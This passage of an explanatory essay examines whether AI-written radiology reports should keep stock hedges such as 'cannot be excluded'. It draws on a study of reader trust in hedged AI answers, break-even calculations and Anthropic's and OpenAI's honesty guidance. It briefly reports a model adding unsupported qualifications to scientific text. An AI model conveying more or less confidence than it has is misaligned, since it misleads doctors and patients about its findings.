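Doctors also disagree about what many of these phrases mean, so there may be no single convention to preserve. The argument for keeping them is strongest for phrases with a fairly settled meaning, such as "unlikely", and weaker for "possibly". A hospital could test whether the model uses a phrase the way radiologists do by comparing CT results for patients whose radiologist-written reports contain the phrase with results for patients whose model-written reports contain it.

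### How readers respond to a model's hedges

The argument for dropping unsupported hedges depends on readers taking them as real doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to hedges in medical search answers. They asked 404 online workers in the US to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions each, and let them look things up.

One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and they chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

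| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less, answer more questions correctly and feel less willing to use the system. People who saw impersonal hedges also agreed less and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges, but no difference between these two groups was statistically significant. Neither kind of hedge changed how capable or honest people thought the system was.

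Most professional hedges are impersonal. "Cannot be excluded" is much closer to "It's not clear, but" than to "I'm not sure, but". First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. If that result carries over to professional hedges, a company that wants people to keep using its product has a commercial reason to prefer impersonal ones.

Readers mostly took the hedges as signs of real uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said it had trouble answering the particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Only a few suggested it was avoiding liability, protecting its credibility or following rules about medical advice. But the researchers had chosen the hedged answers at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right.

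The wording also affected what people blamed for the uncertainty. Among those who saw impersonal hedges, 51.5% blamed poor information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% of those who saw first-person hedges. The AI's own limits were blamed by 7.4% of the first group and 20.7% of the second. So when a model writes "pneumonia cannot be excluded", a reader may well blame the film, even if the model is uncertain because it reads such films badly.

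This supports dropping unsupported hedges, at least for lay readers. Referring doctors have seen stock phrases far more often and may discount them more. They also read reports from the same source for years, whereas these participants read eight answers in one sitting.

### Why random hedges helped

It may seem odd that meaningless hedges made people more accurate. The likely reason is that the AI was wrong half the time and people believed it too often, so almost anything that made them more sceptical would have helped. Kim and colleagues separated the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong. These are the shares of participants' final answers that were right, according to the researchers' statistical model:

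| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

An impersonal hedge therefore cost readers 11.7 points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained them 15.2 points when it was wrong. Whether hedging pays depends on how often the hedged answers are wrong:

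break-even error rate = loss when right ÷ (loss when right + gain when wrong)

For the impersonal hedge, the break-even rate is 11.7 ÷ 26.9, or 43%. If fewer than 43% of the hedged answers are wrong, the hedges do more harm than good. That rate may be too high, because people who saw some hedges seem to have put extra trust in unhedged answers. Compared with the group that saw no hedges, the loss is 5.4 points, the gain is 15.0 points and the break-even rate is 26%.

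An error rate of 10% is well below either figure. If a model with that error rate added impersonal hedges at random, readers' accuracy on the hedged answers would drop by 3 to 9 points. Their accuracy would rise if the model hedged only on answers that were wrong half the time. These estimates are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis with only four questions of each type, and doctors may respond differently. But they show why an experiment with a very unreliable AI can't justify stock hedges in a much better one.

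First-person hedges seem to have worked partly by making people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges had no such effect on how people handled the AI's unhedged answers.

### The costs of empty and missing hedges

An empty hedge can lead to unnecessary work. In the Rosenkrantz study, the follow-up rate was 75% with "tumor not excluded" and 2% with "benign cyst". At those rates, a model that wrote "tumor not excluded" in 100 reports on cysts it had confidently classified as benign would prompt about 73 extra scans. The effects were similar but milder in the search experiment, where people looked things up online for 34.1% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of those without one. An impersonal hedge added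 about 23 seconds to the time they spent on a question.

Empty hedges also weaken real warnings. A reader who has learned how often a phrase appears for sick and healthy patients should update like this:

odds after the hedge = odds before × (hedge rate for sick patients ÷ hedge rate for healthy patients)

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a model hedges in 90% of their reports and 30% of everyone else's. A patient whose report contains a hedge then has a 25% chance of pneumonia, up from 10%. If the model starts hedging by habit, and does so in 80% of the reports on patients without pneumonia, that chance is only 11%. The reports on patients with pneumonia haven't changed, but a sensible doctor would now pay little attention to the hedges in them. Some doctors may already treat "clinical correlation recommended" this way.

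Removing hedges can mislead people when the AI is wrong, because they tend to believe plain answers. When the AI in the search experiment was wrong, people who saw unhedged answers got only 33.0% of the questions right, compared with 64.7% for people without the AI. Hedging the wrong answers recovered only about half of that loss. Plain answers help when the AI is right. On those questions, people who saw unhedged answers were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without the AI.

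A developer who removes unsupported hedges also has to add hedges where the model is uncertain but doesn't say so. Only deleting stock phrases will make the model's correct findings clearer, but it will also make its mistakes more convincing. Both changes depend on a good estimate of the model's confidence, and asking it the same question repeatedly may not be enough to provide one.

### The case for a separate statement

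Stating confidence separately, as a number, avoids some of these problems, because readers get the customary wording and can still tell whether the hedge deserves attention this time. Kim and colleagues cite two encouraging studies of other AI systems. Bansal and colleagues found that people did better at classifying text and answering questions when they could see the system's numerical confidence. Radensky and colleagues found that accurate confidence signals from a music recommender increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance. Human readers also made better-calibrated forecasts from the Llama 2 paragraphs that included statements such as "with 75% confidence".

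Kim and colleagues, however, note that even experts often misread numbers and charts that express uncertainty, and that people tend to find words more intuitive. They also prefer to put this wording inside the answer, because users might overlook information beside it. For example, a busy doctor who reads only the impression of a report may miss a score in the margin.

The number also has to be reliable enough to include, and ConRad's scores for single sentences aren't yet. It must also clearly refer to the diagnosis. "Chance of pneumonia: 12%" is clear, but "confidence: 12%" beside a hedged sentence could refer to the sentence, the diagnosis or the quality of the film.

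If the model's probability estimate is reliable, there seems to be little reason to keep the stock phrase. "Pneumonia is unlikely (about 12%)" would give the doctor more information than the customary line, with no need to reconcile that line with the estimate. The main reason to keep both during a transition period is to let doctors learn how the model's estimates relate to the phrases they know.

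### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic's account of how its model Claude should behave, says Claude should be a model that "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". This standard is very close to faithful calibration. It rules out unnecessary hedges as well as firm stock lines such as "heart size is normal" when the model is unsure.

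Literal truth does not justify "cannot be excluded", because Anthropic also tells Claude not to create false impressions through technically true statements or misleading implicature. This resembles the stricter standard in van Elswyk's footnote. Anthropic also objects to deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people, and to caveats that aren't necessary or useful.

One passage offers some support for keeping the custom. Under it, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask. The comparison with a radiology report is weak, though a hospital could argue that the report is also a framework with its own understood phrases. Doctors disagree about how much doubt "possibly" expresses, and the doctor reading a finished report may have no way to question the model.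 A hospital would have a much better case if it published a definition for each phrase and made the model follow it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the guidance now follows five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include honesty, which covers being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care, which covers following relevant professional norms. The two can conflict over a customary hedge. If professional norms favour writing "pneumonia cannot be excluded" but the model has no such doubt, honesty favours leaving it out.

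A radiologist who asks for "a standard report" may want the usual wording, the model's real opinion or both. The model could provide both by keeping the usual wording and adding a separate probability. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a passage of the spec that would support this, saying the model should cover all its bases, if possible, when a request is ambiguous.

OpenAI has treated expressing uncertainty as a fairly weak rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines in the February 2025 version, below user-level rules such as "Do not lie". Mowshowitz writes that guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override, so a request for a formal report might change how the model hedges. Anthropic leaves less room for such changes because it wants honesty to work almost like an absolute constraint.

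These standards are the companies' goals. OpenAI calls the Spec a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it perfectly. GPT-6 Astra added unsupported qualifications to scientific paragraphs, which shows how far a model's hedging can depart from its evidence.

Who makes the final statement also matters. If Claude drafts a report in a radiologist's usual style, both may understand that the stock hedge is part of the style and doesn't express Claude's own view. Anthropic calls such statements performative and doesn't count them as dishonest. But the doctor who ordered the X-ray will read the signed report as the radiologist's judgment. If the radiologist signs without reconsidering the phrase, the report will express a doubt that neither Claude nor the radiologist had. Showing the radiologist the 12% before the report goes out would make this less likely, because they could still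 change the wording to match.
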